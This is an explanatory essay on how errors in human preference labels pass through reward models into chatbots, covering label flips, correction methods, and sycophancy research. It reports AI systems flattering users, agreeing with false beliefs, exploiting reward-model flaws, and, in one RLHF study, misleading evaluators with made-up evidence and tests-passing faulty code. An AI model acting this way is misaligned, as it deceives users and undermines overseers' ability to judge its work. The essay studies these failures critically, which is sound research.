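Companies commonly hire these experts as contractors for a single project, which can close suddenly. Some companies use software to monitor working time. Workers complain about unexplained quality scores, overly short time limits, and mandatory unpaid training. Landymore notes that many workers at Scale have accused the company of wage theft. Unpaid training can considerably lower an expert's effective hourly rate. An expert who spends five unpaid hours on training and then works ten hours at $40 an hour before the project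 closes has earned less than $27 an hour.

These complaints do not measure accuracy. The evidence that such conditions cause errors is mostly indirect, and it is strongest for time pressure. The exam's five-minute rule let reviewers approve answers they had not fully checked, and later reviews found many errors. In the Mechanical Turk experiments, slower workers were better at proofreading but not clearly better at transcribing difficult speech. A time limit probably reduces accuracy most when an expert could find the right answer by looking it up or working through the problem again.

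The likely effects of the other conditions follow from how people respond to incentives. Annotators who don't know what a quality score measures can't tell which kind of care will raise it, and may copy whatever the last reviewer seemed to like. Monitoring software can confirm that someone was at the computer, but an expert who spends twenty minutes thinking about a proof may look idle. Ho and colleagues argued that well-paid workers take more care because they have more to lose. Sudden project closures weaken that incentive, because an annotator who expects the project to end next week has less to lose by rushing.

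## Flipped preference labels: from the annotator to the reward model to the chatbot

Wrong preference labels can change the chatbot itself, unlike the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Some labeling errors cancel out between the annotator and the chatbot, while others get worse.

### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose a share $p$ of careful annotators prefer response A to response B, and every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of ending up reversed, whatever the pair contains. The share of labels for A is then

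$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts the labels for A that survive, and the second counts labels for B that turn into labels for A. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, flipped labels shrink the majority's lead but don't reverse it, as in the coin-flip model of careless annotators. Someone who guesses on 40% of pairs flips about 20% of the labels, because half of the guesses are right by luck.

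The Bradley–Terry formula converts the observed share $\tilde p$ into a gap of $\ln\bigl(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\bigr)$ between the two scores. The table shows the result for a pair where 90% of careful annotators prefer A.

| Flip rate (ε) | Observed share for A | Score gap | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
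| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column is a rough guide for pairs on which opinion is fairly evenly split. The number of labels a developer needs to tell which response more people prefer is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Cutting the flip rate from 30% to 20% therefore helps slightly more than doubling the number of labels, so doubling the pay per label would be worthwhile if it achieved that cut. Cutting the rate from 10% to zero is equivalent to collecting only 1.6 times as many labels.

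Flips also make strong preferences look weaker. At a flip rate of 20%, even a unanimous preference appears as 80% agreement in the labels, so no score gap can exceed 1.39. A response with a dangerous error may then score only slightly lower than one with a clumsy sentence.

### When flips depend on content

The formula still holds if the flip rate varies from pair to pair, but some pairs can then have a rate above one half even when the average is low.

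For each pair of responses in a hypothetical dataset, 90% of careful, well-informed annotators would choose the better one. With a uniform flip rate of 20%, the better response gets 74% of the labels on every pair. But suppose a fifth of the pairs concern popular myths, such as the rule about refreezing chicken, and the flip rate is 70% for those pairs and 7.5% for the rest. The average is still 20%, but the better response now gets 84% of the labels on ordinary pairs and only 34% on the myths. More labels would help when the flip rate is uniform, but here they would make the reward model more consistently score the myths above the correct answers.

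A minority of annotators can reverse the preference that the labels record. Suppose 30% of annotators always pick the longer response and the rest judge carefully. If 60% of the careful annotators prefer the shorter response, it gets only 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, of the labels. The longer response gets most of the labels whenever fewer than about 71% of careful annotators prefer the shorter one. Annotators who approve of confident but false answers can have the same effect.

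### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped a growing share of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on the results. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters and are now old and small. They reported that performance hardly changed until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

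The derivation helps to explain this. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips tend to preserve that order. The models did become less confident as the researchers flipped more labels, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, the predictions even became better calibrated, or closer to the actual frequencies. The average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped, which suggests that the original model had been overconfident.

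However, a reward model that keeps 79% of the best accuracy may be little better than guessing, which gets half of the pairs right. The 79%, the lowest figure, came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless chatbots. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a newer reward model on the same dataset, and it got 68% of the test pairs right. If the best accuracy in the earlier experiment was also 68%, the model that kept 79% of it got only about 54% of the pairs right.

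Zhang and colleagues also found a much larger drop on Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered collection of 80,000 pairs. A reward model trained on the original labels was 84% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy fell to 69% when 20% of the labels were flipped and to 61% when 40% were flipped.

The derivation is too optimistic here because it assumes many labels for each pair, but most datasets have only one. The reward model has to average over similar pairs instead, and a large model can also memorise individual wrong labels.

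### From the reward model to the chatbot

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label errors affect the finished model. They trained a large reward model on human choices and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat responses. The researchers labelled the pairs using the large model's scores and corrupted some of the labels. They then trained the smaller model directly on these pairs, without a second reward model, and counted how often its new responses scored higher than those of its earlier version.

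When the error rate was below 30%, each extra ten percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. In the table above, the number of labels needed also rises faster at higher error rates, by a factor of 1.6 between 0% and 10% and by a factor of four between 30% and 40%. Training still improved the model overall when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

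Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of error that were more common on close pairs, and found that all three did similar harm. They concluded that the error rate matters and the type of error doesn't. But in all three cases, the better response was still more likely to be labeled as preferred when the error rate was below 50%. They didn't test errors that make most labels wrong on some kinds of content, like the myths.

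Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on the original preference labels and another with 30% of the labels flipped at random, then used each to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot based on the original labels had a win rate of 74.3%, and the other had 48.7%. These win rates were measured separately, not by comparing the two chatbots with each other. A third reward model, standing in for human judges, scored the chatbots' responses during training. Scores for the chatbot based on the partly flipped labels began to fall late in training, while those for the other kept improving.

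Smaller score gaps alone can't explain this damage. If flips halved every score, the effect would be the same as doubling the penalty for straying from the chatbot's earlier version, so the chatbot would change less. A developer could fix that by halving the penalty. But Zhang and colleagues found that the chatbot trained on flipped labels strayed further than the other one. The most likely explanation is that its reward model had also learned false patterns from the flipped labels, and the chatbot learned to exploit them during training.

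### Why good test accuracy can mislead

A developer normally tests a reward model on pairs held back from the training data. These pairs contain the same kinds of responses as the training pairs, but the chatbot will write new kinds. A fault that affects one response in a thousand hardly changes the test result. Yet if the fault gives those responses very high scores, reinforcement learning will make them more and more common.

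In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration with simulated robots. They generated over 52,000 preferences by computer from a known reward, trained reward models on them without adding errors, and then used those models to train the robots.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
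|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the person from the front in nearly all the training examples. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was better, which was true only until the spoon reached the mouth. The robot then learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, because the reward model scored this higher than actual feeding.

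Tien and colleagues tested four kinds of errors in the preferences, including random flips of 10% of the labels. The robots' performance fell sharply, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For two of the four kinds, accuracy was at least as high as it had been without errors. In one comparison, robots trained with reward models that were 99.5% accurate performed worse than robots trained with models that were 98.5% accurate and had seen less data.

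Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the same thing happens with chatbots. On HH-RLHF, flipping 40% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench only from 66.5% to 64.4%, but flipping 30% lowered the chatbot's win rate by 26 points. These results come from separate experiments, so they aren't exactly comparable. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, add weaker support from simulated walking robots. The reward scores they fitted to preferences bunched in the middle of the range and produced worse movement than the true rewards did, but they attribute this mainly to a shortage of labels rather than to wrong ones.

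A developer therefore also needs people to judge what the chatbot writes after training. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting new preferences during training, so that the data cover the behaviour it produces. If the budget for careful labels is limited, it may be best spent on these late responses.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

Li, Kethireddy and Das (January 2026) tested errors that depend on content in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They again used simulated robots, and they applied the flip formula with a separate rate for each pair. Each time, they flipped the same share of labels but chose different ones. The table shows the robots' final scores (higher is better) for two running and walking tasks with 40% of the labels flipped.

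| Which labels the researchers flipped | HalfCheetah (running) | Walker (walking) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels chosen at random | 309 | 120 |
| Labels on similar movements | 270 | 360 |
| Labels on movements with very different joint forces | 114 | 271 |
| Labels on pairs that the reward model scored as closest | 2 | 113 |

On HalfCheetah, flipping every label on the pairs that the reward model scored as closest, and no others, almost entirely prevented learning. These were the pairs the reward model was least certain about. On Walker, flipping labels on similar movements did less harm than flipping them at random. Li and colleagues suggest that similar movements deserve similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. The results average only five runs and vary a lot, especially on Walker, but the difference between 309 and 2 is too large to be chance.

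Errors from a real AI labeller were relatively harmless in one simple task. A small vision-language model compared images of a cart balancing a pole and chose the wrong one 46% of the time. The system still learned much more than it did when 46% of labels were flipped at random, because most of the model's mistakes were between nearly identical images. An annotator who struggles only with close comparisons may therefore do little damage, and less than one who makes fewer errors but firmly holds a false belief.

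Patterned errors are also harder to remove than random ones. Li and colleagues tested RIME, a method for detecting wrong labels that was built for random errors, against three methods that don't try to detect wrong labels. RIME did not come first in 94% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker, and 56% on a third task.

### How many labels in public datasets are wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published estimates for five datasets in May 2026.

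| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Share flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | people | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | an AI model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and an AI model | 1.4% |

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and no one rechecked these labels by hand. A conflict may mean that the label is wrong, that the model is wrong, or that people disagree. If a dataset has equal numbers of two labels and a model can't predict them at all, its predictions will conflict with about half of them. The 48% figure for SHP, which contains preferences between Reddit comments, is close to that, so it may show that the model couldn't predict Reddit users' tastes rather than that half of the labels are mistakes.

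Another reason the figure for HH-RLHF may be too high is that Pan and colleagues probably split each pair into two responses and labelled one good and the other bad. They list 321,600 items for a dataset that has about 161,000 training pairs. A response can lose a comparison and still be good, but a model that is given only the losing response can't compare it with the winner, so the program may flag a correct preference as an error.

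Low figures can also be misleading. If every annotator believes the kitchen rule, a model can learn to predict their answers, so the program will flag none of them. UltraFeedback's labels may look clean partly because GPT-4's mistakes are consistent.

Older estimates need similar caution. Zhang and colleagues write that 20–40% of the pairs in open datasets may be corrupted, citing Gao and colleagues among others. But most of the figures Gao and colleagues collected are error rates for AI judges and reward models. The only range they give for human annotators is 19–37%, from a test called MT-Bench, and some of those disagreements may be differences of taste rather than errors.

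### Removing suspicious labels

Finding wrong labels by hand is expensive, so researchers have tried to make training less sensitive to them. One method is to remove labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability. Zhang and colleagues split HH-RLHF in half by how well each label matched a reward model's predictions. On questions about harmful behaviour, a chatbot whose reward model was trained only on the better-matching half won 64% of its comparisons, against 40% for one whose reward model was trained on the whole dataset.

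A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, because it keeps the labels that match them. Zhang and colleagues therefore train two reward models side by side, and each selects the data for the other. With 40% of the labels flipped, 83% of the labels that this system ranked as most suspicious were wrong, compared with 78% for a single ordinary reward model. Removing the most suspicious 40% would leave about 11% of the remaining labels wrong with the paired models and 15% with the single model.

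All filters of this kind rely on wrong labels being unusual. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter, which compares each label with those of similar responses, may fail if the errors form a consistent pattern. In the example of popular myths, only 34% of the labels are correct, and those are the ones a filter would tend to remove. Filtering also exaggerates agreement. If 74% of annotators honestly prefer one response and the filter deletes the labels from the other 26%, the reward model will learn that everybody preferred it.

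### Label smoothing and loss correction

Label smoothing keeps every label but treats none as certain. If the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, it trains the reward model as though each marked response had an 80% chance of being the better one. A single label then cannot push the gap between the two responses' scores above 1.39. Without smoothing, the model can keep widening the gap as long as training continues.

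Smoothing reduces memorisation, but it doesn't undo the flips. With enough labels, it further shrinks the score gap that the flips have already reduced. The flips lower a true preference of 90% to 74%, and smoothing lowers the target to 64%. The score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05 and then to 0.59.

Loss correction does the opposite, using the known flip rate to work back to the original preference:

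$$p=\frac{\tilde p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With an observed share of 74% and a flip rate of 20%, this gives 0.54/0.6, or 90%. In training, the developer achieves this by changing the loss, the number that measures how badly the scores fit a label. If $\ell$ is the loss for the recorded label and $\ell'$ the loss for its opposite, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

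The correction is right on average, but it makes the result depend more on chance. At a flip rate of 20%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label gets −0.33. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so a few labels that happen to be wrong can have a large effect.

The developer must also know the flip rate. If the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes 10%, the formula turns the observed 74% into 80% instead of 90%. If the developer assumes 30%, the result is 110%, which is impossible, and training will keep widening the gap. Correcting with a single rate also can't fix errors concentrated in certain topics.

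Zhang and colleagues compared these methods. The table gives the reward models' average accuracy on tests across three datasets.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Loss correction | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Two models filtering for each other | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

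Smoothing and loss correction gained about two points with 20% of the labels flipped, but did slightly worse than ordinary training with 40% flipped. Filtering did best throughout, but it had an advantage because the researchers flipped labels at random, which made the wrong ones inconsistent with the rest. None of the methods fully made up for 40% of the labels being wrong.

### Checking a small part of the data

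The remaining approach is to pay for a small set of trustworthy labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the overall error rate. In *CleanRM* (October 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used a clean 5% to estimate separate error rates for each response.

Their method, also called CleanRM, works with ratings of single responses as good or bad. For each response, one model estimates how likely annotators would be to call it bad if it were good, and good if it were bad. CleanRM uses these error rates to infer the likely true ratings from the noisy ones. It then checks whether similar responses have similar ratings in the inferred data and the clean set, and adjusts the estimated error rates to bring the two closer together. Finally, it trains the reward model with a version of the loss correction that uses each response's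 own error rates.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM, which uses separate error rates for different responses, with simulated errors that were more common for some responses than for others. They measured the results by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. On HelpSteer, ordinary training scored −0.187, which is worse than guessing the average. Loss correction with one error rate for all responses scored 0.100, and CleanRM scored 0.343. Correcting with a single rate therefore gave slightly more than half of the total gain, and using separate rates gave the rest.

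The improvement carried over to chatbots. Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, its safety score was 0.665 with ordinary reward training and 0.794 with CleanRM.

These results depend on the clean labels being right. In the experiments, the "clean" labels were the datasets' original ones, including GPT-4's for UltraFeedback. A developer would have to buy clean labels. Labels for 5% of a 40,000-item dataset would cost $50,000 if an expert paid $100 an hour spent 15 minutes on each of the 2,000 items. That may be a better use of money than a small raise for every annotator, especially if the errors come from false beliefs that a raise wouldn't change.

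The mathematics also assumes that the two error rates for a response add up to less than 100%. This assumption could fail for questions about a popular myth, where most annotators call correct answers bad and wrong answers good. Pan and colleagues have so far tested the method only on single ratings, not on preference pairs.

CleanRM also treats genuine disagreement as error. Pan and colleagues illustrate noisy feedback with two appropriate responses, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They count practical help as the true preference and a choice of empathy as a wrong label. If the experts who supply the clean 5% all favour practical help, CleanRM will learn to correct labels that favour empathy in the other 95%.

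## Raters who approve of wrong answers: sycophancy and persuasive errors

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that thawed chicken can never go back in the freezer and asks how to use up two kilos of it tonight. One response explains that the user can refreeze chicken that thawed in the refrigerator. Another praises the user's caution and offers four recipes. An annotator who shares the user's belief will probably choose the second response, and an annotator with no opinion about refreezing may choose it too because it is friendlier.

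Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter a user who needs correcting. A chatbot can also win approval for its own mistakes by sounding sure or arguing well. When annotators approve these answers, their errors all push in one direction, unlike random label flips, and even annotators who try hard can make them.

### How training amplifies a shared blind spot

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score the agreeing response ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, above the correction. If this happens on many pairs, the reward model will also score agreement higher on other topics, such as vitamins or tax law, and training will make the AI model agree with users more often.

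Collecting more labels from the same annotators doesn't help. A single label favours the wrong response 60% of the time. A majority vote of five people from this pool favours it 68% of the time, a vote of 25 people 85%, and a vote of 101 people 98%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that checking agreement between annotators doesn't remove a shared bias either.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with such a gap. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, and $r(x,y)$ is the response's score, the ideal result of training is

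$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the training. In the simplest case, all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections another. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0.41, the results are as follows.

| Agreeing responses before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
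|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 66% | 94% |

A modest majority among the annotators can therefore become nearly fixed behavior in the chatbot. The effect depends heavily on how the chatbot behaved before this training. If it never agreed with a false belief, training has no such agreement to amplify, so confident knowledge acquired earlier offers some protection.

Real scores vary among agreeing responses and among corrections. Weak training makes a chatbot more sycophantic if agreeing responses score higher on average. Strong training favours the highest-scoring responses, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can make a chatbot more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average. In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that scores often favoured agreement, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

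### Confident answers and agreeable ones

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions about tone and had them write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table leaves out responses where the model refused to answer.

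| Hidden instruction | Workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses contained the most errors of the three groups, but workers reported the fewest errors in them. The researchers' figures are rough, since they cover only about 60 responses in each style and the researchers knew what they were looking for, but a gap of 22 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

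Low pay probably doesn't explain the missed errors, because the median worker earned over £13 an hour. In an earlier part of the study, workers marked down responses that belonged to a different prompt over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. They were also supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but an attention check can't show whether they did. Some of the missed errors may come from low effort, if a confident tone made checking seem unnecessary.

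Raters can also be swayed by agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and closeness to the user's views. A statistical model using these features predicted the annotators' choices 71% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favored truthful responses.

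The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with persuasive responses that agreed with the user, choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each persuasive response. Anthropic had trained the reward model for Claude 2 partly on human choices, and it scored the agreeing response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

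Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They had not written the prompts, so no response flattered them, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. They probably made mistakes because they couldn't tell a convincing argument from a correct one.

Training on these preferences did not always make the model more sycophantic. In one test, the user named the wrong author of a poem. The model went along with the mistake less often when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses, but more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

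### What later studies changed

Users are often right, so agreement is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated warranted agreement from sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI judge to assess how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

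The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and vote between two chatbots' answers. Community Alignment uses annotators from five countries to study differences in values.

| Dataset | All claims | User was right about a fact | User was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter |
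|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was morally wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that annotators generally reward flattery. They cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which covered four other comparisons of preferred and rejected responses and also found more sycophancy in the preferred ones, but only by a small margin.

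A small preference can still matter, because training amplifies it. In HH-RLHF, when one response agreed with the user more than the other, annotators chose it 59% of the time, almost the same as the 60% in the chicken example. The users may have been right in most of these cases. But a reward model trained on many such cases can learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with users who are wrong. The Meta researchers raise this possibility but did not train models on the data to test it.

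Sycophancy also has sources other than preference labels. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from the base model (trained only to predict text) to the finished chatbot. Each base model already moved towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. When the user objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answer, while every version with further training abandoned its answer more often.

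Some of these versions had learned from sample answers but not yet from preferences. A model can therefore learn to give way to an objection without biased preference labels, though such labels may strengthen the tendency. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger chatbots may behave differently.

### Judging answers before and after training

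In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model with RLHF changed people's ability to spot its wrong answers. They hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each answer came with a supporting argument, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Ten students with programming experience judged computer programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

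Raters earned $3 for judging an answer correctly and $1.50 for judging it incorrectly. For programs, their pay ranged from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict.

The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

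| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while true correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of problems can't explain the increase. After training, the model's wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests.

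The evaluators had a bonus for accuracy and tried at least as hard after the model's training as before, but they made more mistakes. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

It is less clear that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded, and the model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

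They reran the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, with full passages for both models, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

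Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to read everything either. That is true of some annotation work, but their paper presented the training as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound plausible. The rerun suggests that a model will learn to answer correctly instead when it can find the answer and the reward model can check it. Annotators who don't have time to read the documents they judge are in much the same position as the original reward models.

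### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

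OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

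Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering response one point below an honest one, and the user signal scores it two points above. If the main signal gets 80% of the weight and the user signal gets the rest, the flattering response ends up 0.4 points behind. Lowering the main signal's weight to 60% puts the flattering response 0.2 points ahead, even though both signals' scores stay the same.

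This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In its first account, OpenAI had simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would show how much of the change that signal caused.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk for some time. The model did well on the standard tests of ability and behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions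 and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that the update had trained the model to win. Good results were likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the user trial looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and let some users volunteer for early trials. In the first account, it had said it would change how it collected feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

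These user ratings differ from paid annotation. ChatGPT users who rate a reply are judging an answer to their own message, so they are also the people being flattered. They have no guidelines and often rate the reply before finding out whether its advice works. Paid annotators usually judge replies to someone else, follow instructions and can be asked to check facts. The case is therefore good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weak evidence about how much paid annotators favor sycophantic replies. Better pay would not have prevented the problem, because the raters were unpaid.

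OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with synthetic users and found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of seven percentage points. No annotator is involved when the profile is added, so better labels alone would not remove the whole problem.

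### More time and specialist raters

The passages that Wen and colleagues used averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading that much takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, but the evaluators had three minutes. Longer deadlines would probably have helped, since the official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. We can't tell from their experiment by how much, because the researchers didn't vary the limit.

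Giving annotators more time helps only if they use it to check the sentences that are wrong. They have little reason to suspect a false claim that is stated confidently, and those who believe it will not use the extra time to look it up. Developers could partly address this by requiring a source for each factual claim, which would tell annotators what to check and give them time to check it.

Specialists already know more of the answers. In the study of tone, the researchers' own careful reading found factual errors in the authoritative responses about eleven times as often as the crowd workers did, though part of that gap may come from the researchers' care rather than their knowledge. Specialists also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught only 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

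The experts also seldom acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a wrong AI assessment and 17% after seeing a correct one, although they said they agreed clearly less with the wrong ones. A developer who records only the final rating would lose much of what the experts noticed. It takes little extra effort to ask them separately whether they agree with the AI and record the answer.

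### AI critiques

An AI model can also read the response first and list possible flaws for the annotator to check. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which such critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. A critique can draw an annotator's attention to a claim they would otherwise have accepted because it sounded confident.

People may also find it easier to judge a criticism than to solve the problem themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46% of a set of Chinese mathematics exam questions. People who critiqued its answers reached the right result 53% of the time, and people who critiqued an AI's critique did so 56% of the time. On an English test with a larger model, people took about 15 minutes to critique an AI's critique and about 22 to answer the questions themselves.

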